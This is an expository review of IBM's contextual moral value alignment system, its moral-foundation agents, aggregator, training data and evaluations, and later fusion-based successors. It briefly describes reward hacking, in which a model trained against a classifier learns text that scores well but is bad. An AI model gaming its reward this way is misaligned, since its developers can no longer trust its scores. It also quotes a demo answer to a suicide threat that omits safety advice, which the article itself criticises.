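# Contextual Moral Value Alignment: IBM's System for Combining Agents Trained on Different Moral Values

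## The problem: one model, users with different moral values

Contextual moral value alignment (CMVA) is the problem of making a language model's answers fit each user's moral values, which differ from person to person. Dognin, Rios and eight colleagues at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center named the problem in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, posted on 19 March 2024. They also proposed a system to solve it, CMVA-GS (GS for "generative system"), which trains a separate model on each of five moral values and merges the models' answers to suit the user.

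The paper gives the example of a company considering whether to automate its manufacturing plant. Automation would raise efficiency and cut costs, which would help the company make a profit. It could also lead to layoffs, and the company believes it should support its employees and look after their well-being. A language model advising the managers has to balance these two aims. Facts about the machinery can't determine that balance, so two firms with the same plant and the same accounts might reasonably want different advice. Dognin and colleagues also describe a sales chatbot that has to treat customers as always right while making money from them.

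### How a reward trains a language model

An ordinary model handles this badly partly because of how developers shape its behaviour. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by probabilities that depend on the text so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training method that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first show the model many good examples of questions with answers, so that it learns to reply rather than just continue the text. Next they collect human judgements about which of several answers is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model rates any piece of text with a single number. In the last stage, the language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts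 the language model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The developers repeat this stage until the scores stop improving.

The basic method does not adjust to the user. The reward model learns from the pooled judgements of many labellers, and the compromise it finds between them becomes the target for all users. Training a model towards one moral value or one fixed reward for everyone is called single-value alignment. In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, a later paper that builds on the IBM system, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) make the same objection to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against a fixed list of written principles. They argue that both methods give a single model a single objective, so neither can represent disagreement between moral perspectives.

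Varshney (2023), one of the ten IBM authors, had already made the objection in political terms in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. He argued that a company that trains one set of values into a closed model imposes them on communities that never agreed to them, and that words like "helpful" and "harmless" obscure this because they don't specify helpful or harmless to whom. He considers the reply that a system with too little moral absolutism may end up with no notion of right and wrong, but dismisses it too quickly as paternalism. The same problem appears in the mathematics below.

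### From fixed weights to the user's own

A first step beyond a single score is to score each value separately. This approach is called multi-objective reinforcement learning, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for cases where values or stakeholders conflict. In the IBM paper, the scores form a vector r = ⟨r₁, …, r_N⟩, where rᵢ measures how well an answer to a given prompt satisfies the i-th moral value.

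Training still needs one number to push upwards, so the scores have to come together again. The usual way is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

rᵀw = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

The raised T is the standard notation for this multiply-and-add. A policy, written π, is the model's rule for choosing the next token, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, J_w(π). In this version, someone fixes the weights w before training starts, so every user gets the same trade-off between values, even if the model is trained on several.

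CMVA replaces w with a list that belongs to the user, the moral profile c = [c₁, …, cₙ], in which cᵢ is the degree to which that person holds the i-th value. The quantity to maximise becomes rᵀc, and the best policy becomes

π*(c) = arg max J_c(π), taken over all policies π.

This change turns the solution from one model into a function that maps each possible profile to a best model. The weights can take any value on a scale, so nobody can train a model for every profile in advance.

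A made-up example with two values shows what the profile does. Suppose a user asks whether to break a hospital's visiting rules to sit with a frightened friend. Answer A is to go in anyway, and answer B is to keep to the rules and telephone. The table shows the scores that reward models for care and for authority give each answer. Its last two columns show the weighted totals for two users, with the weight on care listed first.

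| Answer | Care | Authority | Total for profile (0.8, 0.2) | Total for profile (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

For the first user, A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and B scores 0.50. The second user, who gives the two values equal weight, should get B by a small margin. A becomes the better answer once care has more than about 55 per cent of the weight. If the developer had fixed equal weights for everyone, the first user would have received B, even though A scores 0.28 higher under her own weights. CMVA sets out to remove this loss, which single-value alignment causes.

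The weighted sum has some consequences that the IBM paper does not discuss. A compromise answer C that scores 0.6 on both values would total 0.60 for any profile whose weights sum to one. The better of A and B always totals at least about 0.63, so C would never win, even for a user who wants a bit of both values. Users can also set any weight to zero. If a user does this for care, the care score has no effect, however low it is, because the formula has no fixed term that guarantees a minimum score on any value. The worry that Varshney dismissed therefore has some force here.

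### Two meanings of "context"

The word "contextual" has two meanings in this work. In the paper's motivation, it refers to culture and situation. A response that is acceptable in one culture may be inappropriate in another, and the factory managers need to fully understand their circumstances before they decide. In the formula, context means only c, the user's profile. The scores rᵢ depend on the prompt, so they reflect some of the situation, but the weights stay the same whatever the prompt. A person who defers to authority at work but hardly at all among friends has the same profile in both settings.

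The abstracts of the paper's two versions differ on this point. According to the 2024 abstract, the system takes account of features "extracted from the user's input". In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, *Contextual value alignment*, those features concern the user's moral preferences. This is closer to what the formula contains, although the 2025 abstract still describes balancing values "based on the context".

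In his earlier paper, Varshney meant the wider sense. He borrowed the Hindu idea of viśeṣa-dharma, right conduct that depends on a person's role and circumstances. A soldier may believe in not harming living beings and still fight, and a doctor who believes in truthfulness may lie to spare a patient a shock. Varshney imagined software that would keep adjusting which values it applied according to "a rich notion of the societal context and the current input".

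Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, give a more technical reason for making the weights depend on the situation. Theories that judge an action by its consequences assume that whoever acts can predict them, which is often false in real settings. How far to trust such a theory therefore depends on the circumstances. When Szabo and Modgil account for this in combining moral views, they find that the combined ranking can violate the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if every view ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too. They explain the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every group reverses in the pooled data. The sum rᵀc cannot violate the principle when the weights are positive, because an answer that scores higher on every value has a higher total. Szabo and Modgil's argument implies that this is a limitation,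 which comes from leaving out the situation.

### The five moral foundations

A profile assigns numbers to a list of values, which IBM takes from moral foundations theory. The psychologists Haidt and Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why moral concerns vary between people and cultures yet follow recognisable patterns. It describes what people care about, not what they ought to care about. The theory originally had five foundations, and a sixth, liberty, came later. The definitions below condense those that Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave their annotators in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, and each includes one of their example rules.

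| Foundation | What it covers | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Care | wanting others to be safe, healthy and happy | You shouldn't abuse your kids. |
| Fairness | wanting equal or equitable treatment | Parents should not have a favorite child. |
| Loyalty | unity, and keeping promises to one's group | You should be there for your family. |
| Authority | respect for social roles, duties, privacy and order | You should respect your teachers. |
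| Sanctity | wanting people and things to be clean and pure | You shouldn't do drugs. |
| Liberty (not used by IBM) | wanting people to be free to decide for themselves | It is bad to stop people from voting. |

There is good evidence that people weight these concerns differently. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek found across four studies that liberals consistently endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. The two invented users above differ in much the same way, with one giving care heavy weight and the other weighting the concerns more evenly.

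Dognin and colleagues adopt the original five moral foundations because both their training data and Social Chemistry, an older dataset of moral judgements, use them. They give no further argument for the choice. Wu and colleagues argue that liberty is a candidate whose status as a separate foundation is still under discussion, and that much of the statistical and cross-cultural work supports the five. Ziems and colleagues, who kept liberty, describe it as widely accepted in social psychology. The Wu and Ziems papers cite the same 2013 review for their opposing views.

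### The Moral Integrity Corpus

The data come from the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), which Ziems and colleagues built at Georgia Tech and Meta to expose the moral assumptions in chatbot replies. They started with nearly five million questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, kept 217,700 that used moral and opinionated vocabulary, and gave each one to three chatbots of the time, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo. They filtered out replies that made no sense or had no moral content, then sent a random subset of the rest to human annotators. The corpus contains 38,000 prompt-reply pairs and 114,000 sets of annotations.

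Three annotators worked independently on each pair. Each wrote a "rule of thumb", a short general judgement of right and wrong that bears on the reply, and recorded whether the reply agreed with it. They then estimated how much of the world would accept the rule and how serious it would be to break it, and tagged the rule with zero or more of the six foundations. Each also wrote a revised answer that was either neutral or in line with the rule. In one pair, the question was whether the chatbot would kill the love of its life for $1 million, and the chatbot replied that it would, for the money. The annotator wrote that it is wrong to kill your significant other, tagged the rule with harm and betrayal (the negative sides of care and loyalty), and revised the answer to say that no amount of money would be enough.

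Few cases are so clear. When a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana to relax and to help its anxiety, the rules that could apply included one against harmful substances and one against breaking the law, but also one that trying recreational drugs is okay and another that people should be free to use any treatment that works. MIC is useful for CMVA because the same question can have several revised answers, each written to fit a different moral judgement. The IBM system uses these as its reference answers. The example also shows what is lost when liberty is left out. Ziems and colleagues file the tolerant rule about recreational drugs under liberty alone, so a profile of the other five values cannot represent it. The same is true of a rule elsewhere in the corpus that people have the right to end their own lives.

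The annotators were 186 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All lived in the United States and had passed a test on the foundations and the rule format. About a quarter leaned conservative, and they wrote 22 per cent of the annotations. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that such workers tend to be less religious and more educated than the general population, and that the questions come from a site whose users are disproportionately young or middle-aged men. This is a narrow base for a project that starts from differences between cultures. Testing a system on MIC shows little beyond how it handles disagreement among Americans who do online piecework.

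The tags themselves are not very reliable. Ziems and colleagues had new annotators label the rules again without seeing the conversation, and they report human performance on the foundations as an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the tags a person applies that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct tags that the person finds. It is high only when both are high, and here it runs from 0 to 100. Suppose the original annotators tagged ten rules with sanctity, and a second reader tags eight, of which three match. Precision is 3/8, recall is 3/10, and F1 is about 33. The actual human score for sanctity is slightly lower, at 30.8. Liberty scores 32.1, fairness 35.1, authority 37.8 and loyalty 48.2. Even the highest score, for care, is only 57.3.

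Rarity probably explains some of this, since a few mismatches in a small category like sanctity lower the score sharply. But the boundaries between foundations are also partly a matter of convention. The qualifying test classed "Lying is wrong" as a rule about loyalty and a rule against sharing medical information without permission as one about authority, though a thoughtful person could have put either under fairness or care. A classifier that Ziems and colleagues trained on the tags scored higher than the people did, with 75.3 for care and 40.8 for sanctity, which suggests that the labels follow regular patterns even where individuals disagree.

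Dognin and colleagues take the question, reference answer and moral profile in each training example from MIC. The profiles probably rest on the foundation tags. If so, a model learns how "sanctity" should shape an answer from labels that a second careful reader would often have assigned differently.

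## How the system works: five agents and an aggregator

Dognin and colleagues trained six models rather than one for every possible profile. Five are moral agents, one for each foundation, and the sixth is an aggregator that writes the final reply. To train the agents, they first needed a way to score text for each value.

### Reward models

Dognin and colleagues trained one reward model per value. Each is a classifier that reads an answer and scores it between 0 and 1. One sentence in their paper omits loyalty, but they report results for all five values. The training data came from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), in which Forbes and colleagues collected 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday behaviour. Each rule joins an action to a judgement, and annotators marked which of the five foundations, if any, it involved. For example, the rule that it is rude to walk away while your boss is talking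 comes under authority.

The judgements vary in strength, but IBM reduced them to two labels, 0 for negative judgements and 1 for all others, including neutral ones. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark that uses the same dataset, lists as typical entries that being compassionate is good, saying racist things is bad, and not caring for Christmas is okay. IBM would label both compassion and not caring for Christmas as 1. The reward is the probability that an answer belongs to class 1, so an answer can score well on care if it just contains nothing harmful.

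This affects what the formula rᵀc measures. In the hospital example, a care score of 0.9 meant a very caring answer. A score of 0.9 from these classifiers means only that the answer is probably not a violation. A cautious non-answer might score 0.9 on all five values, and its total would then be the same for every user whose weights sum to one.

The classifiers also had to score a different kind of text from the kind they were trained on. Social Chemistry contains short descriptions of actions, while the agents write replies to questions from Reddit. When Ziems and colleagues built MIC, they tested a related transfer by taking a language model trained to write Social Chemistry rules and having it write rules for MIC conversations. Its rules scored 26.5 out of 100 for word overlap with human-written rules, compared with 26.2 for rules picked at random, although human raters found its rules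 more relevant than the random ones. Classifying text is easier than writing rules, so IBM's reward models may have transferred better, but Dognin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them.

### Moral agents

All five agents started as copies of Open Assistant 12B, an openly available chat model with 12 billion parameters. Dognin and colleagues fine-tuned each copy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the classifier for that agent's value as the reward. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected score, though the paper's equation has "argmin", a misprint for "argmax".

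Once the classifier has scored a batch of answers, PPO estimates an advantage, A, for each token, which is how much better the answer turned out than expected at that point. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. It tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer, and maximises the average of

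min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With a typical ε of 0.2, once a good token has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing until the next batch.

Padhi, Dognin and colleagues describe the full training procedure in *ComVas*, their paper for a 2024 conference demonstration of the system. They divided 28,160 MIC questions into 110 batches of 256. The model's answers had a maximum length of 30 to 40 tokens, and PPO updated the weights four times per batch. Two passes through the questions therefore took 220 steps and 880 updates. Training each agent took about two hours on five A100 graphics processors.

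A model trained against a classifier can learn to produce text that scores well but is otherwise bad, a failure called reward hacking. Developers usually guard against it with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Padhi and colleagues left this penalty out and decided when to stop training by reading the answers after each pass. They saw the English deteriorate in all five agents after the second pass and kept the versions from 220 steps. It is unclear from their wording whether the English in those versions had already started to deteriorate. Checking the English would also miss an agent that repeats fluent stock phrases because the classifier scores them highly.

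Dognin and colleagues then tested the starting model and the agents on 5,000 MIC questions not used in training. For each value, the table gives the average probability, according to that value's classifier, that the answers conform with it. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the gap between the starting model's score and 100 per cent that training closed.

| Value | Starting model | Moral agent | Shortfall removed |
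|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% | 87% |
| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% | 49% |
| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% | 93% |
| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% | 86% |
| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% | 68% |

The starting model already scored 74 per cent or more on every value, which is unsurprising if inoffensive text counts as a pass. Training still raised all five scores, closing at least two-thirds of the gap to 100 per cent for every value except fairness.

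The classifiers that graded the agents were also used to train them. PPO increases whatever the classifier rewards, including its mistakes, so a high score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that a human reader would find the loyalty agent's answers more loyal. Human ratings, or a second classifier trained on other data, would have helped to test this, but Dognin and colleagues report neither.

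The researchers also score each agent only on its own value. A full table would have 25 entries, five values for each of five agents, and would show how training on one value affects an agent's scores on the other four. The loyalty agent might have become less fair to outsiders, for example. The care agent might also score as well on sanctity as the sanctity agent does, which would be worse for the design. If one bland style scores well on all five classifiers, the agents may have converged on it, and the aggregator would then be combining similar answers.

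### The aggregator

The aggregator is also built on Open Assistant 12B. It takes the question, the moral profile and the five agents' answers, and outputs the merged reply. Dognin and colleagues trained it on 91,000 samples from MIC, with 11,400 more for validation and 11,400 for testing. The total matches the number of annotation sets in the corpus, so each set probably supplied one sample.

To save computation, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights. For a weight matrix W, the adapter adds a product BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the narrow dimension, called the rank, was 128. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, this means training 1.28 million numbers instead of 25 million. Training ran for 21,600 steps of 256 samples, or about sixty passes through the data.

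The aggregator's training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one sample this is

L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_ℓ)],

where y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the reference answer and p is the probability that the aggregator gives each one. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, the token adds 3.0.

The aggregator therefore learns to imitate what MIC's annotators wrote. It never trains on rᵀc, the reward that defines the problem. The profile and the agents' answers affect its output only as far as they helped to predict the annotators' words. If the question and profile were enough to predict those words, an aggregator that ignored all five agents would do just as well on this loss.

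Imitation is defensible because a person's considered answer is probably a better target than a weighted sum of scores that inoffensive text can satisfy, and copying it avoids reward hacking at this stage. But the system's ability to balance values then depends on how profiles relate to answers in MIC, and Dognin and colleagues do not explain where the profiles come from beyond mentioning a "moral profile vector from MIC".

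MIC has two possible sources for a profile. One is the set of foundation tags that annotators attached to each rule of thumb. The other is a short questionnaire that Ziems and colleagues used to measure, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly each of the five foundations shaped each annotator's sense of right and wrong. The questionnaire fits IBM's definition of a profile better because it gives degrees and describes a person, while a tag describes a rule.

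The tags are still the more likely source. The corpus's code repository, SALT-NLP's *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, stores them in a field named "moral-vector". Wu and colleagues also used value labels on the prompt-response pairs to divide MIC among the agents of their later system. This evidence is circumstantial, and the IBM paper is unclear on the point.

If the profiles are the tags, the aggregator had little training in balancing values. By SALT-NLP's count, 51 per cent of the annotations involve care, 21 per cent fairness, 19 per cent loyalty, 18 per cent authority and 11 per cent sanctity. These figures total 120 per cent, so the average profile would include only 1.2 values. A graded profile such as (0.8, 0.2) would never occur in training.

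### Does the system route questions?

In the 2024 design, all five agents answer every question, whatever the user's profile, and all five answers go to the aggregator. If a user gives sanctity no weight, the sanctity agent still answers, and the aggregator needs to have learned to disregard that answer. The abstracts of the 2024 paper and its 2025 version, *Contextual value alignment*, both describe the system as integrating "a subset" of the responses. This could suggest a router that sends each question only to suitable agents, but any selection in the 2024 design happens inside the aggregator, where the user can't see it.

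An earlier IBM system was closer to a router. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) trained a program to play Pac-Man with two policies. One pursued points, and the other learned from examples of play not to eat ghosts, even though each ghost is worth 200 points. At every step, an "orchestrator" picked which policy made the move.

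The orchestrator was a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options after seeing a description of the situation, and learns from the rewards which option suits which situation. Here the description was mainly the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat. The reward was

λ × (reward for keeping the rule) + (1 − λ) × (reward in the game),

where both parts include an estimate of future rewards and the user chooses λ. This is in effect a moral profile with two values. When Noothigattu and colleagues varied λ, they found a sharp tipping point. At 0.215 or below the player ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate settings, the orchestrator learned to switch to the rule-following policy whenever a ghost was edible and to pursue points the rest of the time.

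This older system is closer to CMVA's stated aim than the 2024 one in two respects. Its orchestrator trained directly on the weighted reward, and it responded to the situation as well as to the user's weights. It was also easy to inspect, because one known policy made each move. However, it could not blend policies, which Noothigattu and colleagues suggested as future work. Merging makes more sense for advice than for moves in a game, since one answer can contain two considerations.

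It also brings the risk that a system made of ethically acceptable parts may not be acceptable as a whole. Rossi and Mattei (2018) warned of this in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, which set out this line of IBM research. The ComVas demonstration provides an example.

### The ComVas demonstration

ComVas is a web page where people can try the system. The user types a question, chooses from the five values to set a moral profile, and receives the aggregated answer along with seven alternatives. Five come from the moral agents, and two come from an ordinary model, which answers once with no mention of values and once with definitions of the chosen values added to the prompt.

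In Padhi and colleagues' example, the user's girlfriend has threatened to kill herself if the user breaks up with her that evening. The user selects care and fairness and asks what to do. The table compares the main advice in three of the answers.

| Advice | Care agent | Fairness agent | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take threats of self-harm seriously | Yes | No | No |
| Involve a neutral third party, such as a therapist or mediator | No | Yes | Yes |
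| Respect her right to make decisions about her own life | No | No | Yes |

The merged answer repeats the fairness agent's suggestion almost word for word and omits the care agent's warning, although the user asked for both values. The advice to respect her decisions comes from neither agent. It may come from one of the other three, whose answers Padhi and colleagues do not print. The advice appeals to personal autonomy, which fits best under liberty, the foundation that IBM left out. It is dangerous as a response to a suicide threat because the user could take it as a reason not to intervene. None of the three answers includes advice to contact a crisis line or the emergency services.

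The training data may be partly responsible. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion*, observe that MIC's reference answers are usually brief and contain only one or two moral ideas, while chatbots' answers are longer and cover more. An aggregator that imitates the reference answers learns to leave out some of the agents' advice, and the loss gives no extra weight to a safety warning. They also argue that merging whole answers can produce diluted or incoherent advice when the agents' moral commitments conflict, but that doesn't explain this case, because the care and fairness agents' advice is compatible and would fit in two sentences.

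A single example can't show how often the system fails, but Padhi and colleagues chose this one to illustrate the system, and they present the agents' answers as "transparent reasoning" behind the merged one. A careful reader can use the display to notice that the warning is missing. However, the display doesn't explain why it was left out, and someone in that situation may not read past the first answer.

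### Limitations that the authors acknowledge

Running several models at once takes a lot of memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, six separate models of this size would need about 144 gigabytes for their weights alone. A router could reduce the computation by running only the agents needed for the user's profile.

They also expect that some users will hesitate to rely on an answer combined from several sources, especially if they are unsure how reliable the system is. They warn that the agents will inherit any bias or gaps in their training data. If the original data are wrong, reinforcement learning can compound the errors as an agent learns from its own mistakes. In this design the errors could spread further, since the classifiers' mistakes shape the agents' answers, which the aggregator takes as input.

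## What the tests show about the combined answers

Dognin and colleagues tested how closely the finished system's answers resemble the reference answers in MIC using ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between, and ROUGE-Lsum does this sentence by sentence.

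A case that Wu and colleagues printed in August 2026 shows how ROUGE-L behaves. The question is how bad things would be if the world had never started recycling in the 1990s. The reference answer has 12 words: "There could be a lot of pollution. Recycling helps conserve the environment." One of their systems replied in 32 words that pollution would be much higher, because recycling programmes help conserve the environment by cutting waste. The longest shared series is "pollution, recycling, conserve, environment". The F1 version of ROUGE-L is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the texts:

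2 × 4 / (12 + 32) = 0.18.

The reply agrees with the reference but scores only 0.18, mostly because it is longer. A reply that copied the first reference sentence and then added "Recycling harms the environment." would share ten words in order with the reference and score 2 × 10 / (12 + 11) = 0.87, although it would contradict the reference's main point.

### The 2024 comparison

Dognin and colleagues compared CMVA-GS with four baselines. The first was Open Assistant 12B, the model they had started from, without further training. The second and third were Meta's Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their prompts defined the desired values and gave five example questions and answers from MIC for each value. The fourth, Agg13Llama, was the larger Llama model with the examples in its prompt replaced by the five agents' answers and an instruction to combine them.

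| System | Told the values | Fine-tuned on MIC answers | MIC examples in the prompt | Given the agents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMVA-GS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open Assistant 12B | No | No | No | No |
| Llama-2 7B and 13B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agg13Llama | Yes | No | No | Yes |

CMVA-GS had the highest ROUGE scores overall and Agg13Llama the lowest. The untuned Open Assistant model did about as well as the two ordinary Llama baselines, or slightly better. All the scores were low; the axis of Padhi and colleagues' bar chart ends at 0.14. In both papers, the researchers interpret CMVA-GS's lead as better alignment with human values.

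The third column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. CMVA-GS is the only system trained on MIC answers, and the test measured similarity to other answers by the same group of annotators. CMVA-GS could therefore have gained by learning their usual length, tone and phrasing. A model trained on the same answers without any moral agents could gain in the same way.

Two further experiments would have distinguished between these explanations, but neither 2024 paper reports either one. Dognin and colleagues could have trained the same aggregator on only the question and the profile. If it scored as well as the full system, the agents would be adding nothing that ROUGE measures. They could also have kept the full system and randomly swapped the profiles between users. If the system adapts to its users, its answers should then match the reference answers less closely.

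Some test questions may also have appeared in CMVA-GS's training data. Ziems and colleagues put each question to three chatbots. No prompt-reply pair was in both the training and test data, but the same question could be in both with different replies. CMVA-GS receives the question without the chatbot's reply, so the different replies would not distinguish these repeats. Dognin and colleagues do not discuss whether they removed them.

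Agg13Llama is the only baseline that helps show what the agents contribute. The same Llama model scored higher with MIC examples than with the agents' answers. This comparison isn't clean either, because the examples also showed the model what a MIC answer looks like. Still, nothing in the 2024 test shows that the agents' answers help.

The abstract of the 2025 conference version renames the system CVA-GS and repeats the claim that the system, trained on MIC, aligns better with human values than state-of-the-art baselines. Wu and colleagues cite scores from that paper for CVA-GS and a variant, CVA-GS-DYN (presumably "dynamic"), but don't explain how the variant differs.

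### BERTScore

The later comparisons add a second metric, BERTScore, which can give credit for synonyms. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. For each token in the reference, the metric finds the most similar token in the answer. The average of these similarities is the recall:

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),

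where x₁ to x_m are the reference vectors and the yⱼ are the answer's vectors. Precision works the other way round, from the answer to the reference, and F1 combines the two.

In theory the similarities run from −1 to 1, but in practice they crowd together near the top. According to PyPI's *BERTScore*, the download page for the metric's software, good and bad examples get very similar numbers when the underlying model is one of the RoBERTa family, although the metric ranks them correctly. One of the software's developers wrote on GitHub (2023) that two random sentences score about 0.83 with RoBERTa-large. The paper that introduced the metric, *BERTScore* (2019), therefore offers a rescaling,

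rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. With b = 0.83, a raw score of 0.87 becomes 0.24 and a raw score of 0.91 becomes 0.47. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the systems. It does show that a gap of 0.04 can be a large part of the usable range.

### Combined answers against single-value agents

The 2024 test did not include the most obvious comparison, which was with the five agents on their own. Wu and colleagues made that comparison in March 2026, though with new agents. They again started from an Open Assistant model, divided MIC by value and trained one copy on each part with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. IBM's original agents were given only MIC's questions during training, whereas the new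 ones also trained on its answers.

The table gives F1 scores for both metrics. I calculated only the last column, which rescales BERTScore with b = 0.83. The rescaled scores are only a guide because Wu and colleagues do not specify the underlying model.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BERTScore, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority agent | 0.093 | 0.857 | 0.16 |
| Care agent | 0.082 | 0.853 | 0.14 |
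| Fairness agent | 0.125 | 0.863 | 0.19 |
| Loyalty agent | 0.138 | 0.866 | 0.21 |
| Sanctity agent | 0.134 | 0.865 | 0.21 |
| Five whole answers merged | 0.132 | 0.865 | 0.21 |
| CVA-GS | 0.112 | 0.873 | 0.25 |
| CVA-GS-DYN | 0.145 | 0.875 | 0.27 |
| VAS-CFA, best version | 0.169 | 0.885 | 0.32 |

The fairness, loyalty and sanctity agents beat CVA-GS on ROUGE-L, but none of the five agents beats it on BERTScore. CVA-GS-DYN beats the best single agent on both metrics, by 0.007 on ROUGE-L and 0.009 on BERTScore. Since the CVA-GS scores come from another paper, these small leads depend on both teams having used the same settings.

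Care is by far the most common value in MIC and loyalty is much rarer, yet the care agent comes last on both metrics and the loyalty agent comes first. If the scores mainly reflected agreement on values, one would expect an order closer to the reverse. Differences in length or style between the agents' answers could produce this order, but Wu and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

A fairer test would compare the combined system with a lookup that sends each question to the agent for the value in the user's profile. Most MIC annotations carry only one or two values, so a lookup might do well. The reported scores don't show how well it would do, because they average each agent's score over every question. The loyalty agent, for example, is scored even on questions where the annotator cared only about fairness.

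### VAS-CFA: choosing a single moral claim

VAS-CFA, the best system in the table, is the first of two successors that Wu and colleagues built with Djallel Bouneffouf, one of the IBM authors. It merges much smaller pieces than CVA-GS does. After the five agents answer, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, splits each answer into "moral units" that each make one claim. For example, it splits a care agent's advice to promote a child's intelligence, so that the child grows up healthy and prosperous, into separate claims about intelligence, health and prosperity.

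A classifier then scores every claim on each of the five values. Wu and colleagues trained it on MIC's revised answers and their value labels. This produces five lists of scores, which the system combines using combinatorial fusion analysis. It tries all 26 groups of two or more lists, and it can combine the lists in a group by averaging either their scores or their ranks. The choice between scores and ranks matters, as an invented example with two values shows.

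| Claim | Care score | Fairness score | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

Averaging the scores selects claim 1, which is very strong on care, while averaging the ranks selects claim 2, which does reasonably well on both values. Averaging ranks can therefore select a compromise that averaging scores would not. In the tests, combining ranks did slightly better than combining scores, with a BERTScore of 0.885 against 0.883.

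Each kind of average also has a weighted version, which depends on what Wu and colleagues call cognitive diversity. For two lists A and B over n claims, this is

CD(A, B) = √[Σᵢ (f_A(i) − f_B(i))² / (n − 1)],

where f_A(i) is the score that list A gives to whichever claim it ranks i-th. The formula compares how quickly scores fall from the top claim to the bottom one. It doesn't compare which claims come top. If care scores three claims 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 while fairness scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the two values disagree completely and their cognitive diversity is zero. It is therefore a poor measure of moral disagreement. Weighting by it also made almost no difference, changing the BERTScore by at most 0.0002.

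The last step undermines the comparison with CVA-GS. Each of the 26 groups puts forward a claim, and the system keeps the one closest to the human-written reference answer, then uses GPT-style paraphrasing to turn it into a reply. This selection gives the method an advantage in the test, but nobody could do it in practice because a real user's question has no reference answer. The score of 0.885 is therefore an upper estimate of what the method could achieve with a good way of choosing claims without a reference answer.

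### MCF-CVA: repeating the fusion

Wu and colleagues removed this problem in their second system, MCF-CVA, which selects its answer without using the reference. It uses the same kind of agents and again splits their answers into claims, but then scores every pair of claims. In the recycling case, the five answers yielded 14 claims, which made 91 pairs.

Fusion now happens in layers. The system combines the five lists of scores in all 26 possible groups, using each of four methods, which gives 104 new lists. It keeps the five with the greatest average diversity from the rest and repeats the process with them. It stops when the highest diversity falls below 0.05 or after six layers. Then it averages the ranks in the five remaining lists, and GPT-4.1 nano turns the top pair of claims into an answer. The process stopped at the second layer for nearly half of the 11,375 test questions and reached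 the sixth for only 74.

MCF-CVA scored 0.910 on BERTScore, and 0.901 with a single layer, so a single layer accounts for most of its lead over earlier systems. Wu and colleagues also tried multi-agent debate, in which each agent reads the other four answers and revises its own over two rounds. Debate scored 0.870, barely above the loyalty agent alone.

The CMVA paper also tests the fusion method on judging whether described actions are clearly wrong, this time combining five ordinary text classifiers. The best single classifier was right 89.7 per cent of the time, and the final combination 92.2 per cent. The best first-layer combination had reached 93.3 per cent, so further layers did not help here. This is decent evidence that fusion can improve a prediction. But each case in this task has one correct label for everybody, and CMVA began from the objection that moral questions often have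 no such answer.

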